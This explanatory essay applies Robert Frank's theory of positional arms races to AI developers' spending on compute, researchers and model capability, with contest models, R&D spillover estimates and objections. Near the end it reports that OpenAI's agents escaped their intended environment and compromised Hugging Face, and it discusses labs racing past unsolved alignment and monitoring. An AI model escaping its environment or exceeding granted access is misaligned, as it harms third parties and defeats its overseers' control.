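# Robert Frank's positional arms races and the spending race among AI developers

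## Frank's theory of wasteful competition for rank

Robert H. Frank, an economist at Cornell University, has argued since the 1980s that competition for rank wastes a very large amount of money. When a reward depends on how people compare with their rivals, each has reason to outspend the others. When they all spend more, the ranking stays the same and less money is left for other uses. Frank calls this a positional arms race. Most of his examples come from household life (houses, cars, interview suits, schools), but other writers have since applied the theory to spending on AI.

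Frank first made the argument formally in 1985, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods*, which starts from the observation that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. *Luxury Fever* (1999) argued for taxing consumption, and *The Darwin Economy* (2011) rebuilt the theory around natural selection. In the most recent statement, an essay called *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?* (2024), Frank contends that positional arms races cause larger losses than every other kind of market failure.

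### Positional goods and positional externalities

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. The value of a nonpositional good depends little on what others have. Frank took both terms from the economist Fred Hirsch and explains them with two imaginary choices in a 2005 paper, *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*.

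Suppose people can have either a 4,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 6,000 square feet, or a 3,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house that is bigger than their neighbours'. When the choice is between four weeks of vacation while others get six, and two weeks while others get one, most people choose the four weeks, even though everyone else gets more. Housing is therefore positional and vacation time nonpositional. The difference is one of degree, since people also care somewhat about the absolute size of a house and about how much vacation others get.

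A positional externality is the loss one competitor's spending causes others by lowering their rank. Frank (2004) used the example of job interviews in a lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*. If some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the rest look worse by comparison, and their best response may be to buy expensive suits too. Once they all have, each candidate has paid for a suit but has the same chance of getting the job as before.

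### Why everyone overspends

Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, writes a person's utility (the economist's measure of how well off someone is) in a form that covers Frank's 1985 model:

U(x, y, S)

Here x is spending on a positional good, y is spending on everything else, and S is status. In Frank's version, S is a person's rank in x, the share of other people who spend less on the good. A person with income z splits it between x and y, so y = z − x. Utility rises with x, y and S.

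Consider one dollar moved from y to x. The person gets slightly more house and slightly less of everything else, which is the ordinary trade-off. But the dollar also lifts them past a few neighbours who were spending almost the same amount, and that has value as well. So they go on moving money until

value of the extra x + value of the rank gained = value of the y given up.

Someone indifferent to rank would stop buying x when more of it was worth no more than the y it displaced. But everyone is tempted to buy more to gain rank, so everyone spends past that point. People with higher incomes still outspend people with lower ones, so each person's rank in x ends up equal to their rank in income. Any one person could gain rank by spending more alone, but nobody gains when everyone does it. If they all cut back and kept the same order, each would have the same S and a better balance between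 x and y. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, derive the same overspending and also find that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on conspicuous consumption, and utility is lower at each level of income.

A variant that Hopkins solves exactly gives some sense of the magnitudes. Status there depends on the gap between a person's own x and the average x, multiplied by a weight α. If everyone earns 100 and α is one half, each person would spend 50 on x and 50 on y without status concerns, but 60 and 40 with them. Everyone is average in both cases, so the extra ten units spent on x buy no status, and they come out of y. In Hopkins's logarithmic version, well-being in this example rises and falls with the product of the two amounts, which drops from 2,500 to 2,400. That is about what a person would lose from a 2 per cent cut in income. The loss is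 smaller than ten units because the extra x, such as a bigger house, is still useful in itself. Frank's much larger estimates of waste rest on a further empirical claim that in rich countries, beyond some point, more of x has almost no value apart from rank.

A concern with rank produces an arms race only if rank matters more in one domain than in another. Frank gives the example of two rival nations that divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than a rival may be galling, but having fewer weapons may mean the end of independence, so both nations arm, neither gains security, and both consume less. If relative consumption mattered to them as much as relative armament, Frank writes, there would be no arms race. In terms of the balance above, the rank lost in y would cancel the rank gained in x, and nobody would have a reason to overspend on either. The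 loss in Frank's theory is therefore always whatever less positional use the money would otherwise have had, and showing that those other uses are just as positional would refute him.

### Antlers, helmets and dangerous jobs

Frank's signature example is the bull elk. In *The Darwin Economy*, a 2011 Carnegie Council talk, he described the antlers that bulls use to fight each other for mates, which are four feet across and weigh 40 pounds. Mutations for larger antlers spread one after another because each helped the bull that carried it, but antlers are now so large that they get bulls killed when wolves chase them into dense woods. Only relative antler size decides a fight, so no bull could gain by shrinking his own antlers alone. If the bulls could vote to shrink every rack by half, the same bulls would win the same fights and all of them would escape wolves more easily.

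Frank does not conclude that competition is generally harmful. In a column that the Taipei Times carried in 2009, he contrasted the antlers with a mutation for keener eyesight in hawks, which helps both the individual hawk and its species. He treats Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that self-interested trade serves the common good, as a special case. It fails where rewards depend on relative performance, as Frank thinks they usually do in markets.

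Frank's most developed human example is workplace safety. Dangerous jobs pay more, so a parent might take one to afford a house in an expensive district with a good school. But a good school is one that is better than the others nearby. When all parents accept more risk for more pay, they push up house prices in the better districts. Half of all children still attend bottom-half schools, and the parents have given up safety without gaining rank in income.

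Frank supports this explanation partly by ruling out others. One rival account is that powerful employers withhold safety equipment. Suppose a guard rail is worth $50 a week to a metalworker and costs $30 a week to maintain. An employer who installs it and cuts the wage by $40 leaves both sides $10 better off, so even a greedy employer would install it. Another common account is that workers do not know the risks, but this fits coal mining badly, because miners had watched relatives die of black lung for generations. In a 2001 paper, Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein estimated how much concern for rank affects the value of safety. US agencies then valued a statistical life at about $4 million when they judged safety rules. Frank and Sunstein recommended between $4.7 million and $7 million, because a rule makes everyone safer at once and so no worker loses rank.

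### Taxes and binding rules

One remedy is a rule that limits every competitor at once. Frank borrows his example from the economist Thomas Schelling. When ice hockey players are free to choose, they skate without helmets because a bare head gives them a slight edge in seeing and hearing. Yet in a secret ballot, the same players often vote unanimously to make helmets compulsory. They already understand the danger, so warning them about it would not change their choice.

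Private agreements of this sort are hard to sustain elsewhere. Candidates for a banking job might all prefer to spend less on suits, Frank notes, but each could gain by breaking an agreement to do so. A hockey league has a fixed membership, a referee who can see who is wearing a helmet, and the power to keep an offender off the ice, but job candidates have none of these. For such cases Frank relies on Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can negotiate freely will settle a harm efficiently themselves, and that when they can't, the law should place the burden on whoever can adjust at the lowest cost.

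When the state steps in, Frank prefers taxes to bans. He models this on pollution policy, where he says taxes achieved the desired cuts at one-eighth the cost of prescriptive regulation. Taxes cost less because those who find it easy to cut back do most of the cutting, while those who find it hardest can pay the tax and carry on. This is acceptable because the harm depends on total spending and hardly at all on who does it.

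The tax he proposes would replace the income tax with a steeply progressive tax on each household's annual consumption. Nobody would need to keep receipts. A household would report its income, as now, and the change in its savings over the year, and the calculation would be

taxable consumption = income − savings − standard deduction.

Frank suggested a deduction of $10,000 per person in 2024, so a family of four that earns $150,000 and saves $30,000 would pay tax on $80,000. Rates would start low and rise. In the Carnegie Council talk, he imagined a top rate of 100 per cent for a household spending $4 million a year, so that a $2 million addition to a mansion would cost $4 million. The owner and the owner's peers would then build smaller additions, which Frank thought would serve them just as well.

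As evidence, Frank points to Manhattan, where many of the richest residents could buy the whole building they live in but seldom occupy more than 10,000 square feet. He thinks most of them would have over 20,000 in Houston or Cleveland. This is decent evidence that the rich respond to prices, but it doesn't show whether they are just as content in a smaller apartment. Frank also concedes that, as a side effect, high earners would save more, wealth would become more unequal, and the case for an inheritance tax would grow stronger.

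### Objections and evidence

The broadest attack is Kashdan and Klein's *Assume the Positional* (2006). They accept that positional goods are scarce in a real sense but argue that various mechanisms already limit the waste. They say Frank's case depends on several shaky assumptions: that comparisons of happiness over time are informative, that winner-take-all markets are widespread, that voluntary arrangements don't deal with the harm, and that leisure and government activity are significantly less positional than the things he wants to tax. They add that he neglects the standard economic arguments against expanding government, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes coercion.

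In his published reply, *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*, Frank thanked his critics for a careful reading and first addressed their complaint that he lacks "libertarian sensibilities". He had already laid the groundwork for an answer in the 2004 lecture, where he accepted John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others. He argued that positional externalities meet this test because they do tangible harm, such as leaving people with a worse school, that those affected cannot easily avoid. He treated harm as necessary but not sufficient for intervention, since free societies tolerate insults and other harmful speech. On the size of government, he argues that the state must tax something and may as well tax waste. This only partly answers his critics, because he also wants to spend the extra revenue on roads, medical research and much else,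 and they distrust that expansion.

The assumption about leisure and government matters most because it restates Frank's own condition. The economist Robin Hanson raised the same point on his blog, complaining that *Luxury Fever* gave no evidence that the activities Frank wanted to tax cause more wasteful status-seeking than the ones he wanted to subsidise. Hanson then looked for evidence and, in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, reported four survey studies that compared goods directly. A random sample of Swedes treated income and cars as highly positional, and leisure and car safety as much less so. Another study found houses and cars more positional than vacation and insurance, although concern with rank was considerable even for the latter two. Two studies by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put vacation time, health and safety among the least positional items, and physical attractiveness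 and intelligence among the most.

The surveys support Frank on leisure and safety but not on government. Solnick and Hemenway found that people were *more* likely to make positional choices about public goods than about private ones, which is a difficulty for Frank, who wants to move money from mansions to public projects. A reader commenting under Hanson's post also remarked that what people say in surveys needs testing against what they do. In a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, *Against Makeup?*, Hanson thought the data supported subsidies for health and insurance and a tax on work relative to leisure. He wondered whether people like Frank would apply such findings consistently or cite only the convenient ones.

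The libertarian economist David Friedman argued in *Following Arguments Where They Lead* that if education is mainly about outranking others, society spends far too much on it. In his argument about safety, Frank treats school quality as relative, yet his 2005 paper lists better public education among the nonpositional goods that tax cuts for the rich have displaced. He could reconcile the two by separating what children learn from the places at the top schools, but he seldom draws that distinction, though his theory needs it.

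The economist Donald Boudreaux objects on moral grounds. He grants that people care about relative standing but denies that government policy should embody this concern, any more than it should embody people's natural bias against foreigners. Frank replies that bank robbers act from greed, a base emotion, yet nobody concludes that the law should ignore bank robbery. This reply is only partly convincing, because robbery takes something the victim plainly owns, while Frank and Boudreaux disagree about whether anyone is entitled to a rank. Frank's better answer is that relative standing matters for reasons that have little to do with envy. A family in a light car, however contented, runs about five times the risk of dying in a collision if the other vehicle is one of the huge ones that richer households now drive.

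Frank's statistical evidence concerns what he calls expenditure cascades, in which the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them follow, and so on down the income scale. Across 181 US school districts, he and two co-authors found that the median house price rose by about $38,000 for each one-unit rise in the ratio between the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile and those of the median family. The analysis controlled for median income, the share of retired people and school spending, but not for land prices or nearness to a large city, so it establishes little more than a correlation. Hopkins also points out a theoretical difficulty. In models like Frank's of 1985, where only rank counts, each person's spending depends on the incomes below their own, so extra money at the top cannot affect the middle. A cascade requires people to care about the size of the gap between themselves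 and those above them.

That change to the model undermines part of Frank's claim that everyone can cut back together without losing anything they value. When only rank counts, everyone gains from cutting back together. The same holds in Hopkins's model if people resent those above them and also enjoy being ahead of those below. But if people compare themselves only with those above, the spending schedule that maximises total welfare leaves the richest person worse off. That person's display harms others, but they suffer from nobody else's and were already spending as they pleased. Some of the empirical work Hopkins cites does find that people compare themselves only with those above. Since total welfare rises, compensation could in principle leave everyone better off, but a scheme that balanced its budget would have to tax the ordinary consumption of the poor to subsidise that of the rich.

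## Why AI spending can be seen as a positional arms race

Nobody appears to have explicitly applied Frank's theory to AI, so the case for doing so rests on similar arguments by economists, journalists and executives. In the closest academic parallel, *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, Kuhle (2026) models people who spend heavily on education to reach the top of the pay scale, and suggests that companies training AI models are in much the same position.

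In one version of the model, a share α of a person's income reflects real productivity, and the rest comes from beating other people to monopoly profits. When extra schooling earns someone another dollar, only α of that dollar is new output, and the rest comes out of other people's incomes. But each person counts the whole dollar when deciding how much to spend on schooling, so everyone spends too much. How well this describes AI depends on how large α is for AI labs or, in Frank's terms, how much a lab's reward depends on its rank.

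### Compute

Most of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 total, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

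Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add the software company Oracle and compare the five firms' spending with the US economy:

| Year | Capital spending, five firms ($ billion) | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

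The percentages are approximate, because the firms also build abroad and spend some of the money on things like warehouses. Even so, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at only about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Financial analysts expect the same five firms to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia argued in 2024 that rivalry between firms was a cause of AI spending, separate from demand. Large spending totals aren't enough to establish this, since strong demand would also produce them. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Cahn described Microsoft and Amazon as each escalating to keep up with the other. Shortages of land, power and labour made this worse, because a firm that waited to secure them could lose them to a rival.

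In *The gunslinger's dilemma*, Buntz (2026) sets out AI firms' investment choices and their outcomes in a table. If every firm invests aggressively, they end in "costly parity". If they all hold back, spending stays in line with proven demand. But a firm that holds back alone risks losing capacity, staff and customers, so each treats heavy spending as insurance. Buntz adds that executives have a personal reason to spend when others do. If they overspend along with everyone else, they can point to the industry consensus, an excuse they lack if they wait and turn out to be wrong.

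Recent results fit this account, but they also fit others. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Amazon still plans to spend more in 2027. Fear of falling behind could explain this, but so could having more customers than it can serve. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

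### Researchers

Frank and the economist Philip Cook extended the theory to pay in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). In a winner-take-all market, small differences in performance bring very large differences in reward. Such markets tend to arise when one performer can serve everybody. Once people can buy a recording of the best soprano, they have little reason to pay for the tenth best. AI is similar because a company with enough chips can sell one trained model to every customer. A researcher who makes that model slightly better than its rivals may therefore be worth a fortune.

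In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor, so his figure calls for some caution, but the New York Times reported later that summer that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

Few people can do this work, so a researcher who joins one lab has usually left another. If every lab doubles its offers, the researchers get richer and the labs employ roughly the same people. Most of this money is a transfer from shareholders to researchers, which uses up no labour or materials. Frank and Cook found the waste in the number of people whom the big prizes attract. Each entrant considers their own chance of winning but ignores how their entry lowers everyone else's, so too many compete and other occupations lose talented people.

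Kuhle's estimates suggest that the financial reward for moving closer to the top has grown across the US economy. Using IQ as a stand-in for skill, he calculates that one more point added about $4,500 a year to the expected earnings of someone with an IQ of 115 in 1975 and about $16,600 in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. He derives these figures from average and median household incomes, so they are rough and not specific to AI.

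### Model capability

A lab earns the most from a model while few rivals can match it. Dean Ball, who by September 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in June that labs recoup a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was complaining about delays to releases, so he had reason to stress how short this period is. But if he is even roughly right, much of a model's commercial value comes from its rank.

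Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, develop the idea into a formal theory. Digital intelligence capital is their name for a model's general capability, which they treat as an asset, like a factory. A factory can produce just as much after a competitor builds a better one. Zhang and Zhang assume that an AI model's value, by contrast, depends on how it compares with rival models. Customers choose between labs on capability and price. If all prices are the same, a lab's share of the market is

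share = K^θ ÷ (the sum of K^θ across all labs)

where K is the lab's capability and θ measures how strongly customers prefer better models. Take four equal labs with 25 per cent of the market each, and let θ be 2.5, as Zhang and Zhang do. If one lab becomes 10 per cent more capable, its share rises to about 30 per cent and the others fall to about 23. When the others make the same improvement, all four go back to 25. This is Frank's story of the interview suits in another setting.

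A lab that stops investing therefore loses value even if its model works as well as ever. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who says it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. They write the yearly loss of value as

loss = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear and tear, which they set at 8 per cent, and g is the growth of the technological frontier, which they set at 10 per cent. The multiplier δ₁ converts that growth into lost value. The last term is an extra penalty for labs that have fallen behind the leader.

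The paper's most striking numbers come from a computer simulation of this model and are not measurements of real companies. In the simulation:

- A market leader that stops investing loses 23 per cent of its value a year.
- A 1 per cent improvement by one lab immediately takes 2.4 per cent off the value of its rivals' models.
- Labs that have fallen behind lose over 40 per cent a year, and would have to spend about 1.7 times as much to hold their market share.

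These figures are unreliable even as simulations. The 23 per cent is based on a δ₁ of 1.5, but the paper's own formula, δ₁ = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N) for N labs, gives nearly 2.9, which implies a yearly loss of about 37 per cent. The market share of the leader that stops investing also falls from 25 per cent to almost nothing in three years, but a loss of 23 per cent a year would leave it with about 12 per cent.

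A larger problem with using the paper as evidence for Frank is that Zhang and Zhang assume value is relative and do not test whether it is. They also let the frontier advance at a fixed rate whatever the labs do, while in a positional arms race the rivals' own spending pushes everyone forward. The model shows precisely what would follow if customers cared mainly about rank, but Ball's remark about margins, though brief, is better evidence that they do.

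### Nations

Frank's example of two rival nations applies to AI if AI decides which nation is militarily stronger. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent reasoned this way in September 2026. He said "We can't pause" because China won't, and if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His remark comes very close to Frank's condition for an arms race, that falling behind in one domain matters more than going without in the others.

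A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, gives a reason the ranking might matter so much. It argues that democracies have a chance of making powerful AI safe and consistent with liberal values if they lead, whereas authoritarian states would gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad. This argument supports staying ahead, but it doesn't require spending to keep rising. If both sides cut back without changing the ranking, the democracies would stay ahead for less money.

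In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks that only money and physical limits now constrain either of them. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, accepts that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but calls it misleading to assume that countries are in the same kind of fight. It considers the arms race metaphor harmful for countries other than the United States and China, because the metaphor makes their AI policy look like a choice of sides.

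This objection seems right about economic uses of AI. A hospital in Portugal that diagnoses patients faster gains nothing from slower diagnosis in Spain. Frank's military example fits the two superpowers better than it fits other countries, and it fits their armed forces better than their economies.

### A contest among three labs

A worked example of a contest shows how labs can end up spending more than any of them would like. In a contest, everyone pays for their effort and the prize depends on relative effort. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a contest taken from the economist Gordon Tullock as its leading example of competition between AI firms.

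Suppose three labs compete for a prize of $900 billion, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In billions of dollars,

expected profit = 900 × (own spending ÷ total spending) − own spending.

The table shows what one lab can expect in four situations.

| Situation | Own spending ($ billion) | Chance of winning | Expected profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three spend 200 | 200 | 33% | 100 |
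| All three spend 100 | 100 | 33% | 200 |
| This lab spends 100, the others 200 | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| This lab spends 224, the others 100 | 224 | 53% | 251 |

If all three labs halve their spending from $200 billion, their chances stay the same and their expected profits double. But a lab that halves its spending alone sees its expected profit fall from $100 billion to $80 billion. A joint cut is also hard to sustain. If the other two spend $100 billion each, the third profits most by spending about $224 billion, which raises its expected profit from $200 billion to about $251 billion. The other two then have reason to spend more as well. Spending of $200 billion each is the only outcome in which no lab can gain by changing its spending alone.

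At that point, the last dollar a lab spends raises its expected winnings by one dollar and lowers those of each rival by fifty cents. The lab breaks even, but the three labs together lose the dollar because their combined winnings don't change. The fifty cents that each rival loses is the positional externality.

Together the labs spend $600 billion, two-thirds of the prize. In a contest like this, N equal labs together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize, so the waste rises from half the prize with two labs to 90 per cent with ten. This assumes that the prize stays at $900 billion however much the labs spend. If their spending enlarges the prize or benefits outsiders, less of it is wasted.

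### What the race crowds out

How much the race wastes, in Frank's terms, depends on what it displaces. One thing it has clearly displaced so far is cash for shareholders. The free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four firms fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Shareholders might have spent that money on anything, including the big houses that Frank wants to tax, so we can infer little about waste from the drop.

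Other companies' investment is a better candidate. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that US corporate equipment investment "would have been negative" without AI, presumably meaning it would have shrunk. AI companies may be crowding out other firms' investment by outbidding everyone else for electricity, builders and loans, or other firms may have had little wish to invest anyway.

Safety work is the strongest candidate for what the race could crowd out. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could happen. A company will put money and effort into responsible development only while the return at least matches what it could get elsewhere. In a race where the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that cuts back on safety improves its own expected rank and lowers that of its rivals. The rivals then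 have a reason to cut back too, which leads to what the paper calls a "race to the bottom".

This has the same structure as Frank's argument about dangerous jobs. But the parents in his example bear most of the danger themselves, whereas a lab that neglects safety also endangers people who have no part in the race. Fudenberg and Koh model a version of this, in which a disaster wipes out every firm's profits, whichever firm caused it. If the danger is real, the loss could be far larger than anything in Frank's household examples.

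The 2019 paper made a theoretical argument at a time when far less money was at stake. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the link between rank and risk-taking, although an idealised race can't show how real companies behave.

People inside the labs have also become more outspoken. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that his company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought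 both it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly.

These statements are good evidence that safety work lags behind capability, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause, since the problem might be just as hard for a single lab with no rivals. Labs also sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Labs in a race may also give up time more than money, since a lab could double its safety budget and still release a model before its researchers understood it.

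Two of the most prominent lab leaders said they wanted more time when they spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good "so that we can get this right societally". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, saying "I would prefer that." When asked on a separate panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered, "I think so." But neither man thought his company could slow down alone, and Amodei said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement under which both sides did. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a report in the newsletter Transformer, called their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather slow down but none will do so alone.

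Hassabis and Amodei sound much like Frank's hockey players, but the players voted in secret, while Hassabis and Amodei were speaking in public, where it is easy to favour caution. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, has accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

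## Why the spending may buy more than rank

In the three-lab example, extra spending neither enlarged the prize nor affected anyone outside the contest. If better models help their users, or if other firms learn from the labs' research, some of the spending is worthwhile even when the ranking never changes. Some of the spending may also just move money from one party to another, which leaves society as a whole no poorer.

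### Benefits to users

A chatbot that helps someone understand a lease is just as helpful if the neighbours have it too. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues tried to measure this kind of value in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026 they surveyed about 1,900 American users, asking whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide paid only about $14 billion for such tools in 2025.

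The answers behind the average varied widely. Half of users would accept about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. The offers were hypothetical, so people may have misjudged what they would really accept.

A larger difficulty is that the $172 billion measures what Americans would lose if chatbots vanished, whereas a cut in spending would only make them improve more slowly. The rise between the two surveys is a better guide to the effect of a cut. If the average valuation had stayed at its 2025 level of $98, growth in the number of users would have brought the total to about $136 billion. The remaining $37 billion or so comes from users valuing the tools more, partly because the models improved and partly, no doubt, because people learned to use them. That gain is small compared with the $381 billion that the five big technology firms invested in 2025, but it recurs every year and leaves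 out businesses and the rest of the world.

Software security is another measured benefit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that access to the company's Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Everyone who uses the browser benefits. Some of the gain is relative, though, because attackers get better models too, and users are no safer if attackers find new holes as fast as developers close old ones.

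### Knowledge that leaks to other firms

A company's research affects other firms in two opposite ways. It can take their customers, which economists call business stealing and Frank would call a positional externality. Other firms can also learn from the research and use it without paying, which is a spillover. When a company decides how much to spend, it counts the customers it will win from rivals, although society gains little when they switch, and ignores what other firms will learn. Business stealing therefore leads to too much research, and spillovers lead to too little.

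In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured the two effects separately. They could do this because some firms use similar technology without competing for customers, while others compete using different technology. They judged how close two firms were in technology by comparing their patents, and in the market by comparing the industries they sold to. They then tested how each US firm fared when firms with similar technology did more research, and when its market rivals did. A boom in some technology could raise research and productivity together, so they used changes in federal and state tax credits to isolate the effect of the research.

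They found both effects, but the spillovers were larger. An extra dollar of accumulated research raised output across the economy by about 55 cents a year, against about 21 cents for the firm that paid. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and nearly 2,000 firms:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

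private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 per cent

Here 2.345 is a typical firm's ratio of output to accumulated research. The other numbers measure how much output responds to research. The effect on the firm's own output is 0.015, the effect on other firms through spillovers is 0.231, and the output the firm takes from its rivals is 0.043.

On these figures, firms can race each other and still spend too little on research. About three-quarters of what a firm earns from its research is business taken from others, which fits Frank's account of why firms spend, but the research is still worth four times as much to society as to the firm. Lucking and colleagues note that if rivalry had outweighed spillovers, there might have been too much research, "an 'arms race'". They also found that rivals increasingly matched each other's research after 1995.

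The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected, and that half of the value rivals lose is lost output. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, uses Bloom and colleagues' spillover estimates but reworks the accounting, and puts the social return at 6.24 times the private one. The ratio rises mainly because Okumura no longer credits innovators with the full value of the output their rivals lose, so it doesn't show that society gains more than Bloom and colleagues thought.

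Some estimates are much higher. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, compare actual economic growth with growth in a hypothetical world where innovation stopped. They estimate that each dollar of research yields about $13.30 in benefits, according to Innovation Growth Lab's review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026). This is an average over all research, and an extra dollar spent in a crowded field could be worth far less. The review finds little consensus on how large the benefits are.

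Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could transform the economy, includes spillovers from research. A single imaginary planner decides how much to invest and counts every benefit of research, including those that real companies would ignore. Epoch AI therefore added an optional correction, the "R&D wedge". At its default value of 8, the planner treats a dollar of research as if it achieved only as much as 12.5 cents, and so invests less. The wedge is an assumption that Epoch AI calls highly uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 2 to 20. Because the planner has no rivals, GATE also can't be used to test whether competition pushes spending back up, or pushes it too high.

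There is some direct evidence that AI knowledge spreads easily. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that when companies hire AI workers from other firms, the productivity spillovers are two to three times those of traditional information technology. Bidding for researchers may therefore spread knowledge as well as raise pay. But the spread of knowledge also weakens the motive to race. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs that share all their research slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because each lab's work also advances its rivals. Real labs keep some research private and publish the rest late, so some of the motive remains.

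All these estimates concern research, while most AI money is spent on chips and data centres. Experiments that use this computing power can produce knowledge that others learn from, but using it to answer customers' questions mostly benefits those customers.

### Payments that use up no resources

Some of what the labs spend is a transfer. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. So about 56 cents of every dollar its customers paid was profit, and the other 44 cents covered engineers, factories, materials and taxes. If customers had paid half as much for the same chips, Nvidia's shareholders would have been poorer and the customers richer, but the world would have had as many chips and as much labour and electricity for other uses.

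Researchers' pay works similarly. Suppose a lab pays $10 million a year to someone who would otherwise do work worth $500,000 at a university. Society gives up the $500,000 of university work, and the remaining $9.5 million is a transfer to the researcher.

We can't apply Nvidia's margin to all AI spending, since builders and power companies have much lower margins. For chip profits alone to make up 40 per cent of the total, about 71 per cent of the money would have to go on chips with margins like Nvidia's. Counting researchers' pay and other suppliers' profits as well would lower the share needed. Large transfers can also cause waste later by attracting too many people into chip design or AI research, as Frank and Cook describe in winner-take-all markets.

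### Whether there is a race to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States and China are not in a race, because AI competition has no finish line. They also argue that leads don't last, because rivals copy whatever works. OpenAI revealed little about the methods behind its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects (they don't become much more useful as more people join), so an early leader can't easily lock customers in.

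This argument weakens politicians' talk of winning more than it weakens Frank's theory, because the competition among elk for larger antlers has no finish line either. If rivals spend heavily on leads that vanish in months, that is close to what Frank describes. Arbel and Tokson do undermine the idea that the prize is enormous, and with it the reason to spend so much. They accept that an American lead has some value, but no more than a lead in other competitive industries.

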